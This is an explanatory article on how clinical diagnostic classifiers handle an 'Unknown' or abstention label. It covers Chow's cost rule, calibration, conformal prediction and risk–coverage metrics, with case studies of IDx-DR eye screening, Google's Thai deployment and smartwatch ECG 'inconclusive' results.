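# The Unknown label in clinical classifiers: when a diagnostic system should defer

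## What an Unknown label is and when it pays

A clinical classifier is a program that takes patient data, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, and returns a diagnosis. The simplest kind has two answers, "disease" and "no disease". Some systems can also return a third, the Unknown label, which means that the system will not assign a diagnosis. Commercial products word it as "indeterminate", "inconclusive", "no match" or "insufficient quality". Withholding a diagnosis is called abstention. If the system also passes the case to a named next step, such as a radiologist or a repeat recording, the abstention is called a deferral.

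Engineers had worked out the basic theory by 1970. It later became known as the "reject option", and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey it in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). It came late to medical software. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) noted in *Second opinion needed* that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining.

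Suppose a woman's screening mammogram shows a faint patch that could be a tumour or overlapping normal tissue, and a classifier puts her probability of cancer at 30%. If the only possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", somebody has to pick a cut-off. At a cut-off of 50%, she gets "no disease" and goes home, the same answer as a woman whose probability is 0.1%. At a cut-off of 5%, she gets "disease", the same answer as a woman at 95%. Either way, the output leaves out the most useful thing the classifier computed about her, which is that the image doesn't settle the matter. With a third answer, "Unknown", she comes back for a view from another angle, while the women at 0.1% and 95% still get their answers straight away. Whether the extra view is worthwhile can be decided by a simple rule that weighs its burden against the harm of a mistake. But a classification can be uncertain for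 several reasons, and the right next step depends on which one applies.

### Reasons for not knowing

Sometimes the evidence is insufficient because something the diagnosis needs is missing or unreadable. For example, part of the breast may be outside the image, or last year's mammogram may be unavailable for comparison. More data of the same kind could make a diagnosis possible.

Evidence is ambiguous when the program has everything it needs in readable form, but the findings fit more than one diagnosis. Taking the same picture again doesn't help. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a region where the classes overlap, so that patients with the same measurements have different diagnoses, and they point out that more training examples won't help there. They add that the overlap can also be seen as a sign that some feature is missing. Whether evidence is ambiguous or insufficient therefore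 depends on what counts as "needed". The faint patch is ambiguous when only a mammogram is considered, but if a biopsy is an option, the evidence is insufficient because a test is still outstanding.

A third problem is unfamiliar input. When a case is unlike those the system was trained on, nobody can trust the system's score. The image may come from a new model of scanner, or the patient may be far younger than anyone in the training data. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that programs can return reliable-looking results for poor photographs, uncommon lesions and new devices.

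Finally, the true diagnosis may be absent from the system's list. If a classifier built for three kinds of tumour is given a fourth, its three probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so it can't assign any probability to the correct diagnosis. Zoghlami, Kaden and colleagues (2021) make the same point about industrial sensors in *AI-Based Multi Sensor Fusion for Smart Decision Making*, where an outlier may belong to a class the classifier wasn't trained on. This problem overlaps with unfamiliar input but is distinct from it, because a new scanner can produce strange images of a listed disease, and an unlisted disease can look a lot like a listed one.

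Most of the technical literature groups all this under two headings, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A few systems keep separate triggers. The 2026 depression-screening framework *R-GCRED* withholds its recommendation if repeated runs of the model disagree too much or if too little evidence supports the case. Together, the two triggers left 8.7% of cases without a recommendation. That figure alone doesn't show whether the system withheld the right number of recommendations. A system can err by over-commitment, giving a definite answer to a case it should have labelled Unknown, or by over-abstention, labelling a case Unknown when the evidence settles it.

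### The categories clinicians already use

Radiologists already use a label like Unknown. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) standard vocabulary for reporting breast images, has long had a category 0, "incomplete". *BI-RADS v2025* (ACR, 2025) divides it into "Need Additional Imaging Evaluation" and "Need Prior Imaging for Comparison". Both mean that the evidence is insufficient, and each specifies what is missing. On the ACR's (2025) form for contrast-enhanced mammography, the first comes with an instruction to recall the patient for more imaging, and the likelihood of cancer is listed as "N/A". That seems right, because a radiologist should not give a percentage before finishing the evaluation.

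Thyroid pathology has separate categories for two of the reasons. Pathologists classify cells drawn by needle from a thyroid lump under the Bethesda System. *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* lists its six categories: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance, follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy, and malignant. "Nondiagnostic" covers samples that cannot support a diagnosis, such as those with too few cells. "Atypia of undetermined significance" means that the sample has enough cells and they look somewhat abnormal, but they don't clearly indicate a particular diagnosis.

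Neither label means "probably fine". The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management*, using figures from the 2017 Bethesda edition, put nondiagnostic samples at 3–11% of results, with a 5–10% risk of cancer among them. Human experts apply the ambiguous category inconsistently. According to *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance*, a 2025 study, both its frequency and the cancer risk it carries differ several-fold between reports. A program trained on such labels inherits that inconsistency.

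Geneticists have an equivalent too, the "variant of uncertain significance", for a DNA change whose effect on health nobody has yet established.

### Measuring a system with three answers

The usual measures of a diagnostic test are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. An Unknown label complicates both measures, because someone has to decide how to count the patients who receive it.

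Some new measures are therefore necessary. Coverage is the share of cases for which the system does give a diagnosis. The deferral rate is the share that gets the Unknown label, which is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among only those cases that got a diagnosis:

selective risk = wrong diagnoses ÷ diagnoses given

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The classifier can either give an answer for every patient or defer on the 200 it is least sure about.

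| | Answers all 1,000 | Answers 800, defers 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease among those answered | 100 | 60 |
| Missed disease | 20 | 6 |
| False alarms | 60 | 18 |
| Sensitivity among those answered | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity among those answered | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Error rate (selective risk) | 8% | 3% |

Deferral improves every accuracy figure, but the program now flags only 54 of the 100 sick patients, down from 80 with full coverage. Another 40 are waiting for someone to review their cases. Whether patients as a group are better off depends on what happens to those 40, which the table doesn't show. A reported "90% sensitivity" for a system with an Unknown label is therefore incomplete without the deferral rate.

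The choice of 200 deferrals was arbitrary. Most systems compute a confidence score for each case and withhold the diagnosis when the score falls below a threshold, so changing the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats as the full performance profile of such a classifier. At full coverage, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. Deferring more cases usually lowers it, but *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that it doesn't always. If the confidence score is bad enough, the system defers cases it would have diagnosed correctly, and its error rate on the rest rises.

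Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a classifier is right for a fraction *a* of all cases, perfect ranking would give it 100% accuracy at any coverage up to *a*, and an accuracy of *a* ÷ coverage above that. The invented classifier is right 92% of the time, so perfect ranking would have put all 80 of its mistakes among the 200 deferred patients and none among the other 800. It made 24 mistakes among those 800, so its accuracy on them was 97%, three percentage points below perfect. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources: noise in the cases themselves, which no engineering can remove, a model too weak for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training.

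The gains from abstaining can be modest or substantial, depending on the task. In *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider (2021) let a simple statistical model abstain on a prostate cancer dataset whenever its predicted probability fell between 44% and 56%. The model still answered for 86% of patients, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (a summary of accuracy that runs from −1 to 1) rose from 0.438 to 0.558. On a breast cancer dataset, where the model was already good, the coefficient rose from 0.93 to 0.952 when it answered for 98.2% of patients. Both gains are probably slightly overstated, because the procedure searched for the best interval on the test cases.

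### Chow's rule

A risk–coverage curve shows the risk on the cases a classifier answers, for each share of cases it answers. Choosing a point on the curve requires assigning a loss to each kind of mistake and to abstaining. C. K. Chow gave the rule for choosing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and Franc, Prusa and Voracek state it for mistakes with any losses in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). Under this rule, the classifier abstains when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

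In this example, a missed disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a deferral 2. Only the ratios between these losses matter. The probability that the patient has the disease is *p*.

- Answering "no" is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is 100*p*.
- Answering "yes" is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 5(1 − *p*).
- Deferring costs 2 whatever *p* is.

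"No" is better than deferral when 100*p* < 2, or *p* is below 2%. "Yes" is better than deferral when 5(1 − *p*) < 2, or *p* is above 60%. Between these thresholds, the system should defer.

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of "no" | Expected cost of "yes" | Cost of deferral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 4.95 | 2 | "no" |
| 4% | 4.00 | 4.80 | 2 | defer |
| 30% | 30.00 | 3.50 | 2 | defer |
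| 70% | 70.00 | 1.50 | 2 | "yes" |

The woman with the faint patch, who has a 30% chance of cancer, gets a second view. This lowers the expected loss by 1.5 units compared with calling her a cancer case and by 28 units compared with sending her home.

The proof that nothing beats this rule is short. The total cost is a sum over patients, and each decision affects only one term of the sum, so making every term as small as possible makes the total as small as possible. (That stops being true once deferred patients compete for the same few reviewers, and the price of 2 has to include the reviewers' own mistakes.)

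Without an Unknown label, the system should switch from "no" to "yes" where 100*p* = 5(1 − *p*), at about 4.8%. Both answers have an expected cost of 4.76 at that point, and for every other patient the better answer has a lower expected cost. If a deferral costs more than 4.76, deferring is therefore worse than answering for every patient, and the two-answer classifier is the better design.

The deferral band in the example is lopsided, from 2% to 60%, because the two mistakes have such different costs. Many published systems use a symmetric band instead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when the two mistakes have equal costs and a deferral costs a fraction *c* of a mistake, Chow's rule defers between *c* and 1 − *c*. The sepsis models in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025)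 abstain between 25% and 75%. Under Chow's rule, that band treats a missed sepsis and a false alarm as equally bad, and a deferral as a quarter as bad as either. It's hard to believe any emergency doctor would agree with that weighting. With the example's costs of 100, 5 and 2, a patient with a 20% probability would get a "no" from this band, at an expected cost of 20, when a deferral would have cost 2.

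Hospitals may reasonably object that they can't assign a number to the harm of a missed cancer. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives that avoid this. One sets the highest tolerable selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other fixes coverage and minimises selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system ranks patients by the expected loss of the best answer and declines to answer above a cut-off, choosing at random, if at all, only for patients exactly on it. The two alternatives differ from Chow's approach only in how the cut-off is chosen.

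### When the probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that *p* is known. Gandouz and colleagues list this assumption as the main weakness of Chow's method, because a hospital has only a program's estimates of the true probabilities.

The estimates are good enough for the rule if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. For example, of every 100 patients given a 30% probability of disease, about 30 have it. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a deferral rule that uses their confidence has the same fault, as *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) notes. Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients a 1% probability of disease when 6% of them have it. The rule answers "no" for all of them and misses 60 cases, at a total cost of 6,000. Deferring all 1,000 would have cost 2,000. The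 output shows no sign of the error, because the rule does correct arithmetic on a wrong probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

A more direct remedy is to recalibrate the program by checking its scores against a batch of confirmed cases and rescaling them. If patients at a stated 1% turn out to have the disease 6% of the time, the program should print 6%, and the rule will then defer them. This corrects the thresholds but does much less for the risk–coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot show that the common rescaling methods rarely change the order in which a classifier ranks its cases, so a case it is likely to get wrong will usually still rank above an easy one if it did before. A hospital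 needs calibration for the cost rule to work, but to make fewer errors at the same deferral rate it needs better ranking, which usually means a better model or several models together.

Kompa and colleagues give an example where a single probability is a weak basis for a decision. They drew 1,000 resampled versions of a heart disease dataset, trained a simple model on each, and looked at how the predicted risk varied for two patients. One patient had a risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the models. The other had a risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points, and they would flag this second patient as needing more information. Chow's rule with the costs above instead defers the first patient and answers "yes" for the second. Strictly speaking, the rule isn't wrong, because expected cost depends on the average probability, not the spread. But a wide spread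 suggests that the average may itself be off, and that another test could change it substantially.

Unfamiliar input is a worse problem, because recalibration relies on past patients and the new patient is unlike them. Most classifiers learn to tell diseases apart but not which patients are common, so, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, they cannot detect that a case is unlike their training data. Many also grow more confident the farther a case is from the boundary between the diagnoses. A scan unlike anything in the training data can easily be far from that boundary too, and receive a probability of 99.9%. Under Chow's rule, the system then answers "yes" instead of deferring. Catching such a case requires a separate check of how unusual the scan is, before anyone looks at the diagnosis.

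### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is one way to build that check. It ranks a new case against cases with known answers that were held out of training. The ranking provides either a test of whether the new case is unfamiliar or an error guarantee.

The test works like this. First choose a measure of strangeness, for example the distance from a scan to the most similar scans in the training data. Compute it for 99 held-out cases and for the new patient. Suppose that 2 of the 99 are at least as strange as the new one. The new patient's p-value is then

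(2 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03

The added ones count the new case itself. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of finding it among the three strangest is 3%. A hospital that gives the Unknown label to every case with a p-value of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar patients, on average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this formula. The formula does not guarantee how many unfamiliar patients the test will catch, which depends on whether the measure of strangeness responds to whatever is odd about them.

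With a different score, the same ranking yields a set of diagnoses. The program computes a p-value for the patient having each diagnosis on its list and keeps the diagnoses with p-values above, say, 0.10. At that threshold, the set contains the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. A possible but questionable way to assign an Unknown label is to treat one diagnosis in the set as an answer, two as ambiguous evidence, and an empty set as a sign that nothing on the list fits.

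Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, think this is a mistake, and their arithmetic is convincing. With two possible diagnoses, a system could meet a 90% guarantee by giving single correct answers to 80% of patients, single wrong answers to 10%, and both diagnoses to the remaining 10%. It could also meet the guarantee by giving both diagnoses to 90% and single wrong answers to 10%. The selective risk, which is the share of single answers that are wrong, is 11% in the first case and 100% in the second. For choosing which answers to trust, they recommend methods that control selective risk directly.

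The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new one are so alike in origin that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers on tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others, and the guarantee failed. It failed again when they kept the clinics the same and changed only how common each diagnosis was. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. A hospital that installs a conformal system therefore needs confirmed cases of its own to calibrate it.

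Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Kompa and colleagues compare it to telling someone the average five-year survival for their cancer when they want to know their own outlook. In the skin-lesion data of Mehrtens and colleagues, the prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis at the promised rate overall, but more often than that for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

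Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found much the same in Alzheimer's disease, where they audited forecasts of biomarker values rather than diagnoses. They measured coverage, which to them and most others in this field means the share of predictions that contain the truth, not the share of cases that get a diagnosis. Coverage was at the intended level overall, but it fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for patients at high genetic risk or with severe disease. It averaged zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, though people over 80 did worse than that average.

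The obvious fix is to calibrate each group separately, but this is difficult when groups are small. If a group has *n* held-out patients and the system sets its range by the largest error among them, the chance that the range contains the true value is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With five patients that chance is 83%, and reaching 95% takes at least 19. In one of the cohorts, separately calibrated ranges contained the true value for 58% of people with two copies of the main Alzheimer's risk gene, against a target of 95%.

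Luck in drawing the held-out cases also matters, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets a hospital might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon tissue with different small samples, aiming for 90%. With 10 cases in the sample, 19% of the attempts ended up below 85%. With 200 cases, the shortfall disappeared. A hospital typically calibrates once and uses the result on every patient, so it has no later draws to average out a bad one. Collecting 200 confirmed cases is manageable for a common condition, but probably not for each subgroup of a rare one at each new clinic.

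## Unreadable recordings in eye screening and smartwatch ECGs

Chow's rule and conformal prediction assume that the program has usable data. A blurred photograph or a loose electrode can provide very little, so some products check the recording before attempting a diagnosis. Two authorised products that do this have unusually detailed public data. One is IDx-DR, an eye-screening system now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). The other is the heart-rhythm app on the Apple Watch, which competes with a pocket device called KardiaMobile. The eye system's Unknown label mostly reflects insufficient evidence, for which the remedy is to record again, but this is much less true of the watch's label.

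### The image-quality check in IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is an AI system for examining eyes in the family doctor's office. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

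*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes two separate algorithms in IDx-DR. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the first algorithm checks all four for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether they show the right part of the retina. If the set fails, the operator learns within seconds whether to fix the field of view or the image quality. Only a set that passes goes on to the second algorithm, which looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and returns "more than mild retinopathy detected" or "not detected". This second algorithm has a fixed threshold and no label for borderline patients, so an Unknown label from IDx-DR always reflects a problem with the photographs.

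The operator can take up to three sets of images. If the third set fails, the patient gets eye drops that widen the pupils, waits up to half an hour, and has up to three more sets taken. "Insufficient quality" becomes the final result only if those also fail.

The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded these without seeing the software's results. Of the 852 patients with a complete grading, 819 got a diagnosis from IDx-DR, a coverage of 96.1%. Among those 819, it flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5%).

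Reaching that coverage took repeated attempts. The first set of photographs was good enough for only 64.7% of participants. Up to two retakes brought the figure to 76.4%, and the other 23.6% needed the drops. With a single attempt per patient, the same software would have deferred on more than a third of them. A rate of unusable images is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

Ten of the 33 patients whose images were of insufficient quality had the disease, or 30%, compared with about 24% of the patients who got a diagnosis. With so few patients the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that an unreadable eye is a healthy one. Cataracts are one cause of unreadable images, since they cloud the photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues compared the 819 patients they analysed with the 73 they could not, including 40 without a complete reference grading. Of the unanalysed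 patients, 48% had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the unanalysed group and 28% of the analysed group. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide.

Under the IDx-DR instructions, a patient with no result should always have an immediate retest or a referral to an eye care provider, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary. The instructions include a warning that, if the pupils were already dilated, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. This is the right approach because it defers the diagnosis without presuming that the patient is fine.

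The share of people with the disease who get a referral depends on whether clinics follow the instruction. If all ten of those patients see a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease get a referral, or 88.0%. If busy clinics file "insufficient quality" as nothing to report, only 173 do, or 83.2%, below the trial's 85% target.

Retakes help least when the problem is the patient's eye rather than the operator. In a smaller repeatability study, operators ran the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people. Five of the 240 image sets failed, all from the same person. A newer handheld version, LumineticsGo, takes one photograph per eye and has essentially the same quality check, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Taking fewer photographs leaves fewer that can go wrong, but also captures less of the retina. *Autonomous AI-driven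 point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in the same setting with more than 1,200 patients.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system faced harder conditions in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose reply could take ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics trying the system. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and the quality the clinics could deliver.

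Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which is hard for someone without a car or paid leave. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were especially annoyed when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

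The Thai figure of "a fifth" counts images, while the American trial's "4%" counts patients after as many as six attempts, so the gap between them doesn't show that Google's software was much worse. If a patient needs four good photographs and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, 34% of patients will lack a full set, which is close to IDx-DR's rate on the first attempt. The American operators also had time for retakes and eye drops, whereas a nurse with a long queue can't wait half an hour for each patient's pupils to widen.

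The nurses were probably often right about the healthy-looking rejects, since most people who come for screening don't have serious retinopathy. But a blurred photograph is much better evidence of disease than of health, because a haemorrhage may be visible despite the blur, while a retina that looks clear may have one hidden in the blurred part. A quality check that runs before the diagnosis discards both kinds of image. A system could instead accept a poor photograph when the answer is "disease" and reject it only when the answer would be "no disease".

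Beede's team changed what happened after a rejection. At first, every ungradable image led automatically to a referral. As Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains, the team amended the protocol so that eye specialists first looked at the image together with the patient's medical records. That spared some patients the journey, the missed work and the worry. In the terms of Chow's rule, a deferral now cost a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of a day of the patient's, and a cheaper deferral justifies a stricter threshold. (Specialists' minutes are scarce too when a country has 200 of them.)

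*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, covered 7,651 patients screened with the system in the national programme. It reports that 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Because that total combines signs of disease with ungradable images, it can't show how many referrals better lighting would have prevented.

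### What "inconclusive" means on a watch

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes without symptoms, so a short test at a clinic can easily miss it. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal. To take one with an Apple Watch, the wearer rests a finger on the crown for 30 seconds, and an app classifies the rhythm as AF, normal "sinus rhythm", or "inconclusive".

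The FDA authorised the app in 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device. Its summary, which Innolitics also hosts, sets out the rules of the first version:

| Recording | Result |
|---|---|
| Regular rhythm, 50–100 beats a minute, fewer than 4 ectopic (out-of-sequence) beats | Sinus rhythm |
| AF, 50–120 beats a minute | Atrial fibrillation |
| Regular rhythm above 100 beats a minute | Inconclusive |
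| Any rhythm below 50 or above 120 beats a minute | Inconclusive |
| Any other rhythm | Inconclusive |
| Noise or poor signal | Inconclusive, "due to a poor reading" |

Only the last row describes an unusable recording. Someone with a regular pulse of 105 after climbing the stairs gets "inconclusive" even from a clean tracing. The app over-abstains by design here, since the tracing is good evidence that the person doesn't have AF. Someone whose rhythm is neither sinus nor AF also gets "inconclusive", but because the app's list doesn't include the right diagnosis.

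The on-screen message is also vague about the next step, advising users to talk to a doctor if they get the result repeatedly or feel unwell. Nobody else receives the tracing unless the user shares it, so this result is closer to plain abstention than to deferral.

KardiaMobile, by contrast, includes "bradycardia" (slow) and "tachycardia" (fast) among its ordinary results, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Wouters, Gruwez and colleagues, 2025). Its Unknown labels are "unclassified", "unreadable" and "no analysis". The distinction between "unclassified" and "unreadable" is useful because holding still and trying again makes sense when the signal is noisy, but not when the software has no label for the rhythm.

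Apple has since loosened its rules, and version 2 of the app, which the FDA cleared in 2020, can detect AF at up to 150 beats a minute. Innolitics (2020) gives its sensitivity as 98.5% and its specificity as 99.3% for heart rates from 50 to 150. Apple (2020), the company's guide to arrhythmia detection, also lists high and low heart rates as separate results.

### One set of recordings, four ways to count

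Apple's trial of the app's first version enrolled 602 people at five sites, about half of whom were in AF at the time. Each person had a watch ECG and a standard 12-lead hospital ECG recorded simultaneously, and three cardiologists classified the recordings. The app returned a result for 556 people. It labelled 49 of these recordings unreadable and 19 unclassified, a deferral rate of 12.2%.

The two-by-three table below covers everyone with an app result whose hospital ECG showed either AF or sinus rhythm.

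| Hospital ECG | App: AF | App: sinus rhythm | App: Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 236 | 4 | 37 | 277 |
| Sinus rhythm | 1 | 238 | 24 | 263 |

The Unknown column can go into sensitivity and specificity in several ways.

| Treatment of Unknowns | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 236 ÷ 240 = 98.3% | 238 ÷ 239 = 99.6% |
| Counted as errors | 236 ÷ 277 = 85.2% | 238 ÷ 263 = 90.5% |
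| Counted as positives | 273 ÷ 277 = 98.6% | 238 ÷ 263 = 90.5% |
| Counted as negatives | 236 ÷ 277 = 85.2% | 262 ÷ 263 = 99.6% |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. Excluding the Unknowns shows how well the app performs when it gives a definite result, which is what a user with such a result wants to know. Counting them as errors shows how often the app identifies a person's rhythm correctly by itself. The last two rows depend on what people do after an inconclusive result. Counting the Unknowns as positives makes sense if everyone who gets one goes on to have a proper ECG, and counting them as negatives makes sense if everyone ignores the result.

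Apple's headline figures came from the first row. The protocol set goals of 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity but applied them only to recordings that the app could classify. If Unknowns had counted as errors, the app would have missed both goals. The FDA's summary also gives the 85.2% and 90.5% figures, and its discussion of risks mentions that about one reading in eight was inconclusive.

Counting Unknowns as positives produces the highest sensitivity of the four, but it would be expensive in ordinary use. Suppose 10,000 people use the watch, 1% of them are in AF, and the app withholds a diagnosis as often as it did in the trial. About 13 of the 100 people with AF would get an Unknown label, and so would about 900 of the 9,900 without it. Roughly 1 in 70 people with an Unknown label would have AF, hardly more than the 1 in 100 among all users. Sending all of them to a cardiologist makes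 little sense, though a second recording costs almost nothing.

Even a two-by-three table leaves out 46 participants who had no app result, because of an enrolment error or technical faults in the study's recordings, and 13 who had an app result but whose hospital ECG showed a rhythm other than AF or sinus rhythm. The app labelled four of these 13 as sinus rhythm and two as AF, although by its own definitions most of the 13 should have been labelled "inconclusive". Six cases of possible over-commitment out of 13 are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a trial consisting almost entirely of AF and sinus rhythm is an easy test.

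### Independent comparisons

Independent researchers have generally found more Unknowns than manufacturers have. The BASEL Wearable Study tested five devices on 201 patients at a hospital's cardiology service, and *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) reports inconclusive rates from 17% to 26%. The Apple Watch 6 had an inconclusive rate of 18%, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. KardiaMobile had the highest inconclusive rate, 26%, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 69%.

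Unknown results account for much of the difference between devices. *Smart Device Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), the American College of Cardiology's summary of the same study, reports that sensitivity and specificity were similar across devices for the tracings they could interpret. But the Withings watch had a sensitivity of only 58%, 27 points below Apple's, while its inconclusive rate was just 6 points higher. Its Unknowns must therefore have fallen disproportionately on patients who had AF. An overall deferral rate can't show this, which is another reason to report the rate separately for each true diagnosis.

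Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring*, give the best account of why a watch fails to classify a recording. They enrolled 508 heart patients with a wide range of rhythms at three British hospitals, and analysed 483 after excluding 10 with poor hospital ECGs and 15 with a pacemaker driving the heartbeat. The first version of Apple's algorithm left 97 watch recordings (20.1%) unclassified. Poor signal explained only 12 of these, and heart rates outside the permitted range explained another 24. The remaining 61 were labelled "inconclusive", although in 44 of them the hospital ECG showed atrial fibrillation or sinus rhythm, the two rhythms the app is designed to recognise. Cardiologists rated about half of the unclassified recordings as high quality.

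In Apple's own trial, by contrast, 49 of the 68 Unknowns were unreadable. Cardiologists also found 35 of 531 watch tracings from that trial unreadable. So Unknown results can come mostly from bad recordings in one group of people and mostly from rhythms that are hard to classify in another. The usual advice to sit still and try again is much more useful for the first group.

Some of the British Unknown results were also more alarming than others. Eight patients got the label because their heart rate was above 120, and seven of them had AF or a related disorder (atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia). Of the 16 with a rate below 50, nine were in plain sinus rhythm, but three had complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart don't reach the lower ones. A label that gave the reason would help a doctor decide whom to see first.

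The watch had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 91.7% when unclassified recordings were excluded, and 69.1% and 72.6% when they were counted as errors. Briosa e Gala and colleagues conclude from the second pair of figures that the watch "missed approximately 1 in 3 episodes of AF". That wording is harsh, because their percentages imply that of the roughly 60 patients with AF (out of 194) who did not get an AF result, only about 24 were told "sinus rhythm". The other 36 or so got an Unknown label, which is less dangerous than false reassurance. If all of them had followed up that result, sensitivity would have been about 88%.

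The other device in that study, a finger ring called CART, left only 1.9% of recordings unclassified, and its sensitivity was 84.6% even with those counted as errors. It was clearly the better AF detector on these patients. But the ring's alternative to AF is "not AF", which claims less than the watch's "sinus rhythm" and is therefore easier to get right. Of the 48 patients with atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, 28 got "not AF" from the ring, which was literally correct but could still leave them thinking that their heart was fine. The watch incorrectly labelled 22 of the 48 "sinus rhythm" and left 16 unclassified.

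Wouters and colleagues had far better results with 122 patients at a Belgian outpatient clinic. They included only people in AF or sinus rhythm and allowed up to three attempts per device. The Apple Watch and the KardiaMobile 6L each produced insufficient-quality measurements in 10.7% of cases. After three attempts, 3.3% of patients still had no usable result from the watch and 7.4% had none from the KardiaMobile. Both devices had a reported sensitivity of 100%, with Unknowns excluded. The watch's figure is based on 27 of the 30 patients with AF, and counting the other three as misses lowers it to 90%.

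| Study | Patients | Apple Watch Unknowns | KardiaMobile Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's trial (2018) | AF or no known AF | 12.2% | not tested |
| BASEL study (2023) | Cardiology patients | 18% | 26% |
| Briosa e Gala and colleagues (2025) | Heart patients with a wide range of rhythms | 20.1% | not tested |
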